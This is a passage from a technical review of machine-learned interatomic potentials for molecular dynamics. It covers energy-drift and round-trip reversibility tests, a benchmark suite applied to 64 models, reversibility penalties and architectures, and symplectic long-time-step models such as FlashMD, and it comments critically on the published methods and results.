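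CHGNet derives its forces from an energy but still failed the drift test. Its heat-conduction error was 1.72, on a scale where 0 is perfect. That is close to the errors of two direct-force models, 1.68 and 1.73, and well above the 0.34 of the largest eSEN trained on the same data.

The evidence for the correlation is fairly thin. Fu, Wood and colleagues judge it from plots, and at least four of the nine eSEN versions whose test errors they list fail on metals, which leaves at most five to compare. Excluding a few poor models will often strengthen a correlation anyway. They also measured the test error for materials on 5,000 structures from a different database, so it isn't an ordinary held-out error. Failing the test did not always matter. The neighbour cap, the missing envelope and the 512 basis functions made predictions of heat conduction much worse but had little effect on those of the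 other vibrational properties.

A later comparison in *From Evaluation to Design* is less encouraging. It lists energy and heat-conduction errors for twelve models as of May 2026. The rank correlation between the two errors is about 0.40, and leaving out the two known direct-force models only raises it to 0.43. This suggests that deriving forces from an energy is not enough to make test error a good guide to heat-conduction error. It doesn't refute the earlier claim, because the list doesn't show which models pass a drift test and its energy errors come from a different benchmark.

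The same paper has better evidence that smoothness itself helps. It compares three versions of a 30-million-parameter network trained with increasingly strong smoothing. The heat-conduction error fell from 0.77 to 0.63 to 0.49, while the score for identifying stable materials rose only slightly, from 0.807 to 0.817. Three settings varied together, so the experiment does not show which one mattered.

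### Training or the cutoff?

In apparent conflict with the eSEN results, *ALIGNN 2.0* concludes that energy conservation depends mainly on whether training has converged, not on the form of the cutoff. It reports that drift fell steadily as training proceeded, in addition to the hundredfold difference in drift between the trained and undertrained silicon potentials. A smooth envelope did not improve accuracy and often hurt it early in training.

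*ALIGNN 2.0* also finds that a nearest-neighbour graph causes energy jumps that ruin conservation, so the disagreement is only about what happens at the cutoff distance. The crystal structure of silicon may explain much of this disagreement. Silicon atoms sit in shells at 2.35, 3.84, 4.50 and 5.43 Å from any given atom, and the cutoff was 5 Å. At room temperature the atoms vibrate by around a tenth of an ångström, so almost none would cross the cutoff, and the form of the cutoff could hardly matter. In the eSEN tests, atoms in hot metals and large flexible molecules cross the cutoff all the time.

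Step size is a weaker explanation. The silicon test used steps of 1 femtosecond and the eSEN tests on metals used 5, but eSEN without an envelope also failed to conserve energy on molecules with steps of 1 femtosecond.

The "radius" graph in *ALIGNN 2.0* also keeps at most twelve neighbours per atom. In close-packed metals, each atom has exactly twelve nearest neighbours and the next shell is much farther away, so the cap rarely changes which neighbours are kept. In body-centred cubic metals, each atom has eight nearest neighbours and six more only 15% farther out, so the cap cuts through the second group. *ALIGNN 2.0* reports good conservation in close-packed metals and residual drift in body-centred cubic ones, which it links to their higher force errors. The cap could produce the same pattern. Silicon counts against this explanation, since the cap cuts through its second shell too, although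 those atoms are much farther out relative to the nearest ones and may matter less.

Training and design probably both affect drift through the size of the jumps and derivatives. The true energy has no jump at the cutoff, so better training should shrink a learned one, and an undertrained network can be rough everywhere. But good training doesn't remove a jump built into the design. The network with the hard neighbour limit had a force error of 3.01 meV/Å and still drifted by 19 meV per atom, while MACE, with nearly five times the force error, showed no sign of drift. To separate the two effects, researchers could train one network with and without an envelope, save copies at several stages of training, and use each copy to simulate a liquid, where atoms constantly cross the cutoff.

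## Time-reversibility and the forward-and-back test

An isolated mechanical system retraces its path if all its velocities are reversed. A researcher can test a learned model for this property by running it forwards, reversing the velocities, running it again for the same time and measuring how far it ends from its starting state. The test needs no reference data and usually takes minutes. But it is easy to set up wrongly, and most interatomic potentials pass it whether or not they conserve energy.

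### Three uses of the word "reversible"

Write R for the operation that reverses velocities, so R(x, v) = (x, −v), and φ_t for the motion over a time t. The motion is time-reversible if, for every t,

$$R\,\varphi_t\,R=\varphi_{-t}.$$

The left-hand side reverses the velocities, lets the system run for a time t, and reverses the velocities again. The result has to be the state that the system was in a time t ago. Since φ_(−t) undoes φ_t, the condition is equivalent to

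$$R\,\varphi_t\,R\,\varphi_t=\text{identity},$$

which describes the forward-and-back test.

If the acceleration is a function a(x, v), the motion is time-reversible when a(x, v) = a(x, −v). Any force that depends only on positions meets this condition, but friction doesn't because it changes sign with the velocity. A Hamiltonian system is time-reversible if H(x, p) = H(x, −p), which holds for the usual kinetic energy. Valperga, Webster and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning reversible symplectic dynamics* that Hamiltonian systems involving a magnetic field are often not time-reversible, and that reversible systems need not be Hamiltonian.

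Invertibility is a weaker property than time-reversibility. It means that each state has exactly one predecessor, so the past can be computed from the present. A spring with friction is invertible, since its equation has one solution in each direction of time, but it is not time-reversible, because it keeps losing energy after its velocity is reversed.

Greydanus and colleagues (2019) called their Hamiltonian network "perfectly reversible", meaning that it is invertible. Time-reversibility also requires the learned H to be the same for p and −p. In *Time-Reversal Symmetric ODE Network* (2020), Huh, Yang and colleagues trained a Hamiltonian network on noisy data from a double-well oscillator, and its learned energy changed when they reversed the momentum. Such a network conserves its learned energy and is invertible, but it is not time-reversible. Replacing H(x, p) with the average of H(x,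 p) and H(x, −p) would make it exactly time-reversible.

Physicists also call a system in equilibrium reversible if every sequence of states is as likely as the same sequence run backward with the velocities reversed. A simulation with a Langevin thermostat can have this statistical property even though its friction and random kicks prevent any single trajectory from retracing its path. It would fail the forward-and-back test even if it is correct, so the test requires a constant-energy simulation.

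### The round-trip test and a common mistake

The round-trip test has five steps:

1. Choose starting positions and velocities, and save them.
2. Run the model for n steps without a thermostat.
3. Change the sign of every velocity.
4. Run n more steps, with the same positive time step.
5. Compare the final positions with the saved ones.

For N atoms, Hänseroth and Dreßler measure the return error as

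$$d_{\rm rt}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \mathbf r_i^{\rm final}-\mathbf r_i^{\rm start}\rVert^2}.$$

It is worth comparing the velocities too. They should be the exact opposites of the starting ones.

A common mistake is to replace steps 3 and 4 with a run that uses a negative time step. That only checks that φ_(−t) undoes φ_t, which is true of any differential equation solved accurately, so it can't detect friction as reversing the velocities does. For example, a spring with friction, x'' = −x − 0.1v, released from rest at x = 1, has an amplitude of about 0.6 after 10 time units. Integrating from there with a negative time step brings it back to x = 1, because friction adds energy when time runs backwards. Reversing the velocity and integrating forwards instead brings it to x = 0.385, because friction has then acted for 20 time units.

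The test can use a negative time step if the velocities are reversed as well. Huh and colleagues check the definition of time-reversibility directly by reversing the velocities at the start, integrating backwards, and comparing the result with the velocity-reversed forward path.

The correct test would detect the spring with slight negative friction, x'' = −x + 0.001v, which has a force error of only 0.1%. After 100 time units forward and 100 back, its amplitude would be about 10% too large. The spring that is 0.1% too soft would return exactly to its starting point, so passing the test is not evidence that the forces are accurate.

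### Why velocity Verlet passes with almost any force

With velocity Verlet, the test has much less to find. For a particle of unit mass and a force F(x), one step is

$$v_{1/2}=v+\tfrac h2F(x),\qquad x_{\rm new}=x+h\,v_{1/2},\qquad v_{\rm new}=v_{1/2}+\tfrac h2F(x_{\rm new}).$$

Now start from x_new with velocity −v_new and apply the same rule:

$$-v_{\rm new}+\tfrac h2F(x_{\rm new})=-v_{1/2},$$

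$$x_{\rm new}-h\,v_{1/2}=x,$$

$$-v_{1/2}+\tfrac h2F(x)=-v.$$

The particle is back at x with its velocity reversed. The same argument applies to each step, so the whole trajectory retraces itself. This requires only that the force at a given position be the same on both legs. The argument does not use an energy function, and F may have jumps.

A direct-force model therefore passes the test if its forces depend only on positions. Its forces can do net work around a closed loop, an error that a constant-energy simulation would reveal, but the error cancels in this test because the forces do equal and opposite work when the simulation retraces its path. A simulation that heats water by 7 degrees on the way out should cool it by 7 degrees on the way back, until rounding errors grow too large.

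The integrator can also cause a failure even when the model is perfect. With explicit Euler on the exact spring, each pair of outward and return steps multiplies the displacement by 1 + h², where h is the step size. After 10,000 steps each way at h = 0.01, a mass released at x = 1 returns to x = 2.7. A Runge-Kutta integrator has a much smaller but nonzero error. To test the model itself, a researcher should use a reversible integrator or check that the return error does not depend on the step size.

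### How chaos limits the length of the test

Velocity Verlet retraces its path exactly only in exact arithmetic. A computer using double precision rounds each number to about 16 digits, and in a chaotic system this small error grows on the way back roughly as exp(λt), where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 10⁻³ when

$$e^{\lambda t}=10^{13},\qquad \lambda t=13\ln 10\approx 30.$$

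Here t is the time since the velocities were reversed. If λ were 1 per picosecond, even a perfect model would have a return error of 10⁻³ after about 30 picoseconds. With an initial error of 10⁻⁷, typical of single precision, it would reach that return error after about 9 picoseconds.

Chaos can cause a large return error in the forward-and-back test by amplifying rounding errors. To find out whether the error comes from chaos or from the model, the researcher can repeat the test in higher precision, which shrinks an error caused by rounding but not one caused by something like friction in the model. Chaos does not limit constant-energy simulations in this way, because it does not change the total energy.

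### Fourteen tests on 64 interatomic potentials

In October 2026, Hänseroth and Dreßler published the largest set of round-trip results so far, as part of a suite of fourteen tests for interatomic potentials. Each test checks a property that the true energy surface must have, so the correct answer is known exactly without a quantum-mechanical calculation. They ran the suite on 64 pretrained potentials, using small clusters and crystals of ten elements.

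| Property | Tests |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Rotation; reflection; equivalent descriptions of one crystal; no resistance to moving or rotating the whole cluster; a three-atom interaction that fades with distance |
| Consistency between outputs | Force against energy along a bond; symmetry of the force responses; stress against energy; stress against force; the round trip |
| Thermal equilibrium | Temperature inferred from forces; balance of forces and kinetic energy; equal sharing of energy among vibrations |
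| Smoothness | Forces and energy as a bond stretches |

Each test converts the deviation d from the correct answer into a score of exp(−d/d₀), so a perfect result scores 1 and a deviation of d₀ scores 0.37. The round-trip test starts a 13-atom cluster at 30 kelvin and runs it forward and then back, with 100 steps of one femtosecond in each direction. For this test, d₀ is 0.001 Å.

The direct-force models in the suite failed the consistency tests that involve energy or stress, scoring at most 0.21. However, they all scored at least 0.70 on the forward-and-back test, which corresponds to a return error of less than 0.0004 Å.

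| Model | Source of forces | Force against energy along a bond | Symmetry of force responses | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | energy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| eSEN, small | energy | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
| eSEN, small | direct | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.993 |
| ORB-v3 | energy | 0.823 | 0.423 | 0.765 |
| ORB-v3 | direct | 0.208 | 0.129 | 0.707 |
| UMA-M-1p1 | energy | 0.838 | 0.785 | 0.742 |

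The two eSEN models have the same round-trip score, although only one conserves energy by design. UMA derives its forces from an energy and scores well below the direct-force eSEN. The velocity Verlet argument predicts this, and Hänseroth and Dreßler say the result is intended.

### What the round trip does detect

The round trip can detect forces that depend on something other than the current positions. Hänseroth and Dreßler showed this with two faulty versions of a Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for the attraction and repulsion between two atoms. One version rotated every force by 0.05 radians, which made the forces non-conservative. The other updated its list of neighbouring atoms only after an atom had moved a certain distance, so the forces depended on the trajectory's history.

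| Version | Return error (Å) | Energy change in an 800-femtosecond run (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct potential | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | not reported |
| Rotated forces | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | +3.3 |
| Outdated neighbour list | 1.1 × 10⁻² | −0.67 |

With the outdated list, the cluster retraced its path until the first step at which the list differed between the two legs, and then the error rose suddenly. The energy test detected both faults, but only the round trip distinguished them. The round trip can also reveal calculations that give slightly different forces for identical positions, for example because a graphics processor adds numbers in a varying order. It doesn't reliably detect jumps in the forces, because a jump affects the result only if rounding puts the two legs on opposite sides of it.

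The demonstration ran at 900 kelvin, but the tests of the 64 potentials ran at 30 kelvin, where atoms barely move and a neighbour list would seldom need updating. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the same software would pass in a hot liquid. A round trip at the planned simulation's temperature and system size would be more informative.

Numerical precision complicates the comparison between models. The 14 potentials that can run in double precision have a median overall score of 0.91, against 0.71 for the 50 that run in single precision. All 14 belong to the MACE and DPA families, so the difference could come from precision, architecture or both. A single-precision network gives identical forces for identical positions, but a difference in the sixteenth digit of a position can change the seventh digit of a force. The return path then separates from the outward path sooner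 than it would in double precision. This may explain some of the lower round-trip scores, such as those of ORB and UMA.

Numerical error from single precision is too small to explain why the direct-force models fail the bond test. In single precision, the suite's numerical error on that test was about 0.0006 eV/Å for a Lennard-Jones cluster of silicon. A score of 0.21 corresponds to a mismatch of about 0.08 eV/Å, more than a hundred times as large.

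### The overall score and a fine-tuned model

The overall score is the geometric mean of the individual scores, and it ranges from 0.95 down to 0.01. Hänseroth and Dreßler chose this average so that good results could not hide one bad one. But a low overall score doesn't show what is wrong. PET-OAM-XL has an overall score of 0.11 mainly because it failed the rotation test, although it scored at least 0.995 on both tests of conservative forces. A high overall score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, either. The Lennard-Jones potential scored 0.99 but describes most real materials poorly.

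Hänseroth and Dreßler also tested whether the suite could identify a model that fails in simulation. They fine-tuned a small general-purpose MACE potential on 572 structures of molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. They used three methods: adjusting all the weights freely, training small added matrices while freezing the original weights (LoRA), and continuing to train on some of the original data (multi-head). They then simulated a sulfur crystal, which was not in the fine-tuning data, with a thermostat set to 300 kelvin.

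| Model | Force error, molybdenum disulfide (meV/Å) | Force error, sulfur crystal (meV/Å) | Overall score | Simulation of sulfur crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 252 | 175 | 0.91 | completed 10,000 steps |
| All weights free | 55 | 501 | 0.04 | failed at step 140 |
| LoRA | 60 | 791 | 0.88 | completed 10,000 steps |
| Multi-head | 151 | 578 | 0.99 | completed 10,000 steps |

The model with all weights free had the lowest held-out error on molybdenum disulfide and reproduced the energy barrier that the fine-tuning was meant to capture. In the sulfur simulation, it reached 1,960 kelvin within 100 steps and then crashed. Its force error on sulfur was nearly three times that of the original model, which could have served as a warning, but the other two fine-tuned models had even larger errors on sulfur and ran without trouble.

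Conservative, reversible forces can still be wrong enough to destroy a simulation. The failed model had perfect scores on the round trip and on both tests of conservative forces, because its architecture guarantees these properties and fine-tuning cannot remove them. But the model did badly on tests of the energy surface, such as whether a three-atom interaction fades with distance.

This is good evidence that held-out error can miss a serious fault, but limited evidence that the overall score predicts failure, because it comes from one starting model, one crystal and a single failure. The score of 0.04 also exaggerates the difference, because a single test score at the permitted minimum of 10⁻¹² multiplies the overall score by 0.14. The LoRA model had the worst smoothness score of the four, 0.20, but its simulation was stable.

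### Training a network to be reversible

A network that predicts rates of change from the whole state can learn spurious friction, so reversibility is a useful thing to teach it. Huh and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss. With φ̂ for the learned motion over one time step h, the penalty at each point of a trajectory is

$$\big\lVert R\,\hat\varphi_h(z)-\hat\varphi_{-h}(z_R)\big\rVert^2,$$

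where z is the state on the forward path and z_R is the matching state on the path that starts with reversed velocities. The penalty is zero for a perfectly reversible model. It discourages a term like εv but has no effect on a spring that is slightly too soft. It roughly doubles the training time.

The experiments compared this network with a plain network and a Hamiltonian network on three reversible oscillators. The training trajectories were short and noisy, and the test trajectories were two to seven times as long. The table gives mean squared errors, which can be compared within each row.

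| System | Quantity | Plain network | Hamiltonian network | Plain network with reversal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | trajectory | 4.05 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Spring | energy | 9.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Two-well oscillator | trajectory | 50.81 | 17.40 | 13.78 |
| Two-well oscillator | energy | 6.14 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Driven oscillator | trajectory | 39.21 | 24.09 | 6.50 |
| Driven oscillator | energy | 446.61 | 211.02 | 5.94 |

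On the spring, the model trained with the penalty conserved energy about as well as one with a built-in Hamiltonian. Reversibility can be enough when there is only one coordinate. If a reversible oscillator starts at rest on one side and next comes to rest on the other, it must then retrace its path to where it started, because reversing a velocity of zero changes nothing. It therefore repeats the same closed orbit, and its energy can't drift. With more coordinates, the velocities rarely all reach zero at once, so the argument doesn't carry over.

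The driven oscillator is the clearest success. An outside force changes its energy, so a Hamiltonian network has little advantage, but the motion is still reversible if the driving force is also run backward in time. The evidence is weaker for the two-well oscillator. The paper's introduction reports an improvement from 50.81 for the plain network to 10.85 for a Hamiltonian network with the reversal penalty. Adding the penalty to the ordinary Hamiltonian network improves the result from 17.40 to 10.85, with standard deviations of 17.74 and 12.62.

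Huh and colleagues also tested the penalty on a chaotic system with three variables, in which R changes the sign of all three. The penalty reduced the trajectory error and gave a Lyapunov exponent close to the true one, which the plain network underestimated. But a penalty makes a model only approximately reversible. On the spring, a penalty weight of 1,000 brought the relative mismatch between the two directions below 0.1% without making the predictions worse.

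### TREAT and the missing velocity reversal

*Physics-Informed Regularization for Domain-Agnostic Dynamical System Modeling* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a related penalty in a model called TREAT. An encoder turns past observations into hidden variables, a graph neural network g gives their rates of change, and a decoder turns the hidden variables back into positions and velocities. The penalty compares the forward path with a reverse path that starts where the forward path ends.

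The paper correctly defines time-reversibility using the operation R. But its formula for the reverse path, and the algorithm in its appendix, start from the unchanged end state and follow −g, which is the same as using a negative time step without reversing the velocities. If the solver is accurate, the reverse path matches the forward one for any g, including one with friction. The penalty therefore measures how accurately the solver integrates the learned equation, and gives little or no information about time-reversibility.

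TREAT's results are consistent with this interpretation. The table compares TREAT with LG-ODE, which is similar but lacks the penalty, and with a graph network that uses the penalty of Huh and colleagues. The values are mean squared errors multiplied by 100.

| System | Reversible? | LG-ODE | Graph network with Huh penalty | TREAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five balls joined by springs | yes | 1.743 | 1.412 | 1.118 |
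| The same, driven | yes | 1.893 | 2.110 | 1.453 |
| The same, with friction | no | 0.972 | 0.595 | 0.594 |
| Triple pendulum | yes | 1.416 | 596 | 1.253 |

TREAT reduced the error by 36% on the reversible springs and by 39% on the springs with friction. If its penalty enforced reversibility, it should help less, or do harm, when friction is strong. Huang and colleagues argue that the benefit is numerical and extends to irreversible systems, and their proof uses only general properties of step-by-step integration. The penalty may well help because it favours equations that are easy to solve accurately. LG-ODE's value for the same penalty rose during training, which suggests that its learned equation was becoming harder to solve.

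The table doesn't compare the two penalties fairly, because the graph network with the Huh penalty had to start from states estimated by interpolation, while TREAT and LG-ODE inferred theirs with an encoder. Huang and colleagues attribute the very large error on the triple pendulum to the interpolation, since small differences at the start grow quickly in that system. A separate experiment kept TREAT's encoder but replaced its penalty with one modelled on the earlier paper's, and the error on the reversible springs rose to 1.679. But TREAT's hidden variables have no designated velocities to reverse, so it is unclear what a reversal penalty means for them.

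### Building reversibility into the architecture

Valperga and colleagues made reversibility exact. Their network learns a map T from one state to a later one, and builds it from an invertible network g as

$$T=R\,g^{-1}R\,g.$$

Since applying R twice changes nothing, R T R = g⁻¹ R g R = T⁻¹. This equality is the definition of time-reversibility for a single jump, and it holds whatever weights the network learns. They also prove that a reversible map can be written as R g⁻¹ R g if it can be smoothly deformed into the identity through other reversible maps. If T is symplectic, g can be symplectic too.

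Velocity Verlet has the same structure. If g updates the velocity for half a step and then the position for half a step, the factor R g⁻¹ R updates the position for the other half step and then the velocity. The learned version replaces these fixed half steps with trained ones, so it can cover a much longer interval.

Valperga and colleagues tested the design on a driven pendulum and the Hénon–Heiles system. The map gives the pendulum's state one driving period later and the Hénon–Heiles system's state at the next crossing of a chosen surface. The training sets had only 100 and 300 points. The researchers compared a plain network, a symplectic network called SympNet, and two versions of their own design, one that was only reversible and one that was both reversible and symplectic.

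The version with both properties predicted trajectories better than SympNet and closely reproduced the pattern of regular and chaotic orbits. The version that was only reversible also did very well on Hénon–Heiles. These results suggest that reversibility is useful in addition to symplecticity, at least when data are scarce. The paper presents its results as plots, with errors averaged over a few trajectories, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Both systems reduce to maps of two variables, and it's an open question how much reversibility alone would help in a simulation of atoms, which has thousands.

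## Symplectic maps and models that take long time steps

In an ordinary simulation, much of the good long-run behaviour comes from the velocity Verlet integrator, which is time-reversible and, with conservative forces, symplectic. A long-step model replaces this integrator, so it has each property only if its designers build it in.

### Preserved area

Write z = (q, p) for a list of n positions and n momenta, and z′ for the state one step later. The Jacobian M of the map is the table of derivatives of z′ with respect to z. The map is symplectic if, at every state,

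$$M^{\top}JM=J,\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}0&I\\-I&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where I is the n × n identity matrix. (J is a fixed matrix here, not the Jacobian of the forces.)

With one position and one momentum, the condition is that M has determinant 1. A small patch of starting states may turn and stretch into a sliver, but its area stays the same. The exact motion of the spring only rotates the patch. Explicit Euler has a determinant of 1 + h², so the patch's area grows at every step by the same factor as the energy.

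With more coordinates, two small displacements **a** and **b** span a parallelogram, whose projection onto the plane of each position and its matching momentum has a signed area. A symplectic map preserves the sum of these areas, **a**ᵀJ**b**. This condition implies that the map also preserves volume in the space of states, but it is much stricter than preserving volume alone. For 64 water molecules, the symplectic condition imposes 662,976 equations at each state, compared with one for constant volume.

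A map that conserves energy exactly can still give wrong averages if it doesn't preserve volume. Suppose a map moves the spring's state around its circle by an angle of 1 + 0.1 sin θ per step, where θ is the current angle. The energy stays constant, but the states crowd together on one side of the circle. Over a long run, the mass spends about 10% too much time in one part of its swing and 10% too little in the opposite part. Bigi and colleagues explain in *Learning the action* that a map preserving both volume and energy leaves unchanged any probability distribution that depends only on energy, including the distribution at thermal equilibrium.

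### What a long-step model gives up

Velocity Verlet updates velocities and positions in turn, each by an amount that depends only on the other, so every update preserves phase-space volume whatever the force is. The updates are also symplectic if the forces are conservative, because the Jacobian of the forces is then symmetric. A direct-force model therefore loses symplecticity but still preserves volume and remains reversible, while a long-step model can lose all three properties.

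### FlashMD

FlashMD is a graph neural network that predicts each atom's displacement and new momentum from the current positions and momenta. Bigi and colleagues trained separate models for time steps of 1 to 64 femtoseconds, some on water alone and some on a million examples from a wide range of materials and molecules. The network conserves total momentum by construction. It learns reversibility only approximately, from time-reversed copies of the training data, and nothing enforces symplecticity.

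The errors in position, momentum and energy all grow with the length of the time step, apparently as a power law rather than exponentially. Chaos limits how far ahead a model can predict in any case. In water, a small difference between two states grows by a factor of e in about 137 femtoseconds. Behler and colleagues say that beyond tens of femtoseconds a model has to sample from a range of possible future states instead of predicting a single one.

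The symplectic error also rises quickly, which the *FlashMD* paper calls alarming, but its measure of that error is flawed. For each of 100 coordinates in a water structure, Bigi and colleagues compared the quantity

$$\frac{\partial p_i'}{\partial p_i}\frac{\partial q_i'}{\partial q_i}-\frac{\partial p_i'}{\partial q_i}\frac{\partial q_i'}{\partial p_i}$$

with 1. That is correct for a coordinate that moves independently of the others. When coordinates interact, the exact condition is a sum of such terms over all the starting coordinates, and this formula keeps only one of them. For two equal masses joined by springs so that they vibrate at frequencies of 1 and 2, the exact motion over one time unit gives 0.866. The shortfall grows roughly as the fourth power of a short stride, so even a perfect model would appear to get worse as the stride lengthened.

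A better test would be to choose two random displacements **a** and **b**, compute M**a** and M**b** by automatic differentiation, and compare (M**a**)ᵀJ(M**b**) with **a**ᵀJ**b**. It needs two directional derivatives instead of the full Jacobian, which Bigi and colleagues considered impractical to compute during training.

The evidence on energy is clearer. In a constant-energy simulation of water with 4-femtosecond strides, the total energy drifted fast enough to make a long run impossible. Two copies of a 16-femtosecond model, saved at different stages of training, had similar errors in position and momentum, but one predicted states whose energies were consistently off, which would have cooled a simulation step by step. Bigi and colleagues therefore used the energy error to choose which copy to keep. Adding the energy error to the training loss slowed training without improving the models.

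They also rescaled the momenta after every step to restore the energy. With E and E′ for the total energy before and after the step, and K′ for the kinetic energy after it, the factor is

$$\alpha=\sqrt{1-\frac{E'-E}{K'}}.$$

This keeps the energy constant but does not make the map symplectic, and the remaining error shows up as unequal temperatures for oxygen and hydrogen. The table gives the temperature deviations from a target of 450 kelvin, with rescaling and a global thermostat.

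| Training data | Stride (fs) | All atoms (K) | Oxygen (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | −0.3 | −5.4 |
| Water | 4 | −0.1 | −20.4 |
| Water | 16 | 0.1 | −10.7 |
| General-purpose | 1 | −0.5 | −58.6 |
| General-purpose | 4 | 0.4 | −31.2 |
| General-purpose | 16 | 0.1 | 8.6 |

Hydrogen deviates in the opposite direction by about half as much, because there are two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen. The average over all atoms is always within a degree of the target, so it hides the imbalance.

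The largest imbalance comes from a model with a stride of 1 femtosecond, even though one-step errors are smallest at short strides. That model takes 16 times as many steps per picosecond as the 16-femtosecond one, so a consistent error can accumulate over more steps. A fair comparison between strides would therefore use the error per unit of simulated time, not per step. A thermostat that acts on each atom separately removed the imbalance, but it also slowed diffusion, as it does with direct forces.

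Rescaling also takes up much of the time saved, because the energy has to be calculated separately. FlashMD simulated water 195 times as fast as the ordinary method when it didn't rescale, and 50 times as fast when it did. The ordinary simulation used steps of 0.25 femtoseconds but would have been stable with steps of 0.5, so a fairer figure with rescaling is about 25 times as fast.

### One function that generates the whole step

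*Learning the action* makes the map symplectic by construction. The network outputs a single number S, which depends on the midpoint between the old and new states, q̄ = (q + q′)/2 and p̄ = (p + p′)/2. The derivatives of S give the step:

$$q'-q=\frac{\partial S}{\partial \bar p},\qquad p'-p=-\frac{\partial S}{\partial \bar q}.$$

These are Hamilton's equations with finite changes in place of rates. Because the second derivatives of S do not depend on the order of differentiation, MᵀJM = J holds for any network weights, provided the equations have a well-defined solution. S is closely related to the action, which is the kinetic minus the potential energy, integrated over time along the path.

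For the spring, the exact function is

$$S=2\tan\!\left(\tfrac h2\right)H(\bar q,\bar p).$$

This is close to hH only when h is small, so a learned Hamiltonian isn't enough for long steps. At h = 1, using hH would rotate the state by 0.93 radians instead of 1.

Time-reversibility requires only that S stay the same when p̄ changes sign. In the reversed step, the old and new states swap places and all momenta change sign, so the midpoint has the same position and the opposite momentum. The displacement q′ − q must then change sign while p′ − p stays the same, and the derivatives of an even function of p̄ meet both conditions. Bigi and colleagues enforce this symmetry by averaging the network's output over p̄ and −p̄.

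Training is straightforward, because both ends of each training step are known and so is the midpoint. In a simulation the new state is unknown, so the program has to find it by iteration:

1. Guess the new state with a direct model of the FlashMD type.
2. Average the old state and the guess to get a midpoint.
3. Differentiate S at that midpoint to get a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing, or for a fixed number of rounds.

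On the spring, this iteration converges only for h below π/2, a quarter of an oscillation. Bigi and colleagues make it converge for larger h by blending each new guess with the previous one. If the iteration stops before converging, the step is only approximately symplectic.

### Direct and symplectic versions compared

The researchers compared direct and symplectic models on several systems, using reference data from velocity Verlet with a small step.

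| System | Step | Thermostat | Direct model | Symplectic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three orbiting bodies | 256 reference steps | none | orbit slowly turns, energy poorly conserved | orbit and energy stable |
| Liquid argon | 16 fs | none | heats rapidly | energy well conserved |
| Liquid water | 2 fs | strong, global | large energy drift, oxygen and hydrogen at different temperatures | both faults shrink with more iterations |
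| Germanium telluride (GeTe) | 30 fs | weak, global | temperatures of the two elements up to 20 K apart | temperatures equal after 16 iterations |

Argon is the cleanest test of energy conservation in atoms because it was simulated without a thermostat or correction. The energy drift for water accounts for the heat exchanged with the thermostat. The three-body test started from the same state as the only training trajectory, so it shows that the model is stable but not that it can handle new orbits.

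In water, the liquid's structure and the diffusion of its molecules also approached the reference as the number of iterations rose. The GeTe simulations lasted 6 nanoseconds, or 200,000 steps, and followed the slow relaxation of a glassy material. The direct model did nearly as well in these simulations, with a relaxation curve barely outside the statistical uncertainty of the reference. A modest temperature imbalance therefore does not always make the result of interest inaccurate.

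Unequal temperatures are a warning sign, but a small difference can be harmless. A shadow Hamiltonian need not have the usual kinetic energy term, so energy can be shared slightly unevenly even with a sound integrator. With velocity Verlet on the spring at h = 0.5, the average kinetic energy is about 6% below the average potential energy. To judge an imbalance, one can compare it with that of an ordinary simulation.

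The comparisons do not isolate the effect of symplecticity, because the symplectic models are also exactly reversible and the direct ones are not. The iterations also take computing time. For 100 picoseconds of solid aluminium, the symplectic model with 30-femtosecond steps took 0.227 hours, against 1.389 hours for an interatomic potential with 1-femtosecond steps. It was six times as fast with a thirtieth of the steps, so each step took about five times as long. The symplectic model saved no time for water and argon, whose reference potentials are simple formulas.

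### Does a shadow Hamiltonian exist?

Bigi and colleagues argue that their symplectic models have a shadow Hamiltonian, which would explain why the models conserve energy well. The theorem they rely on applies to a family of maps, one for each step size h, that changes smoothly with h and leaves the state unchanged at h = 0. But they trained each network at a single large step. They assume that training at other values of h would have produced networks that vary smoothly with h.

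This is doubtful for the trained networks. Training for the atomic models cut the learning rate whenever the validation score stopped improving, and that decision can change abruptly as the data change. The general-purpose models also used absolute errors, whose gradient jumps at zero.

More seriously, the exact S is not always smooth in h. For the spring, it becomes infinite at h = π, half a period. By then every state has moved to the opposite side of the circle, so the midpoint is always the origin and does not determine the step. This point, called a caustic, comes at only about 1.6 times the step at which velocity Verlet becomes unstable on the spring.

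In a system with many vibrations, the fastest one reaches a caustic first. An O–H bond in water vibrates about 100 times per picosecond, which puts caustics near 5 and 15 femtoseconds. A general-purpose symplectic model worked on six materials with 2-femtosecond steps, but its 16-femtosecond version failed on liquid water. Bigi and colleagues think a caustic is the most likely cause, and the estimate of 15 femtoseconds supports this explanation. They suggest caustics may also explain the moderate energy drift of two other materials at 16 femtoseconds.

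Even with a smooth family, the theorem would give only a weak guarantee at the long step sizes that make these models useful. A conserved shadow energy also helps only if it is close to the true energy. On the spring at h = π, velocity Verlet is symplectic and exactly conserves v² + (1 − h²/4)x². But the coefficient of x² is negative, so v² and x² can both grow without limit while the conserved quantity stays the same.

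It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the learned step is the exact motion of a system whose Hamiltonian varies in time and repeats every step. This holds if the equations for the step remain solvable as S is scaled down to zero. Such a system preserves area, but the periodic variation can add energy to it, as regular pushes do to a swing. The results for argon and GeTe are therefore good evidence about those models at those step sizes, but a new material or a longer step needs its own energy test. That test is informative for a symplectic map, since energy conservation was a very good guide to the accuracy of the other results when Bigi and colleagues varied the number of iterations.

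### Hamiltonian Flow Maps

*Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps* (January 2026) gets long steps without a midpoint or a generating function. Its network predicts ū, the average velocity and force over a coming interval Δt, from the state at the start. If the start moves forward along the trajectory while the end stays fixed, the remaining displacement, Δt ū, must shrink by the amount just covered. This gives a condition that the network can learn from:

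$$\bar u-\Delta t\,\frac{d\bar u}{dt}=\begin{pmatrix}v\\ f\end{pmatrix}.$$

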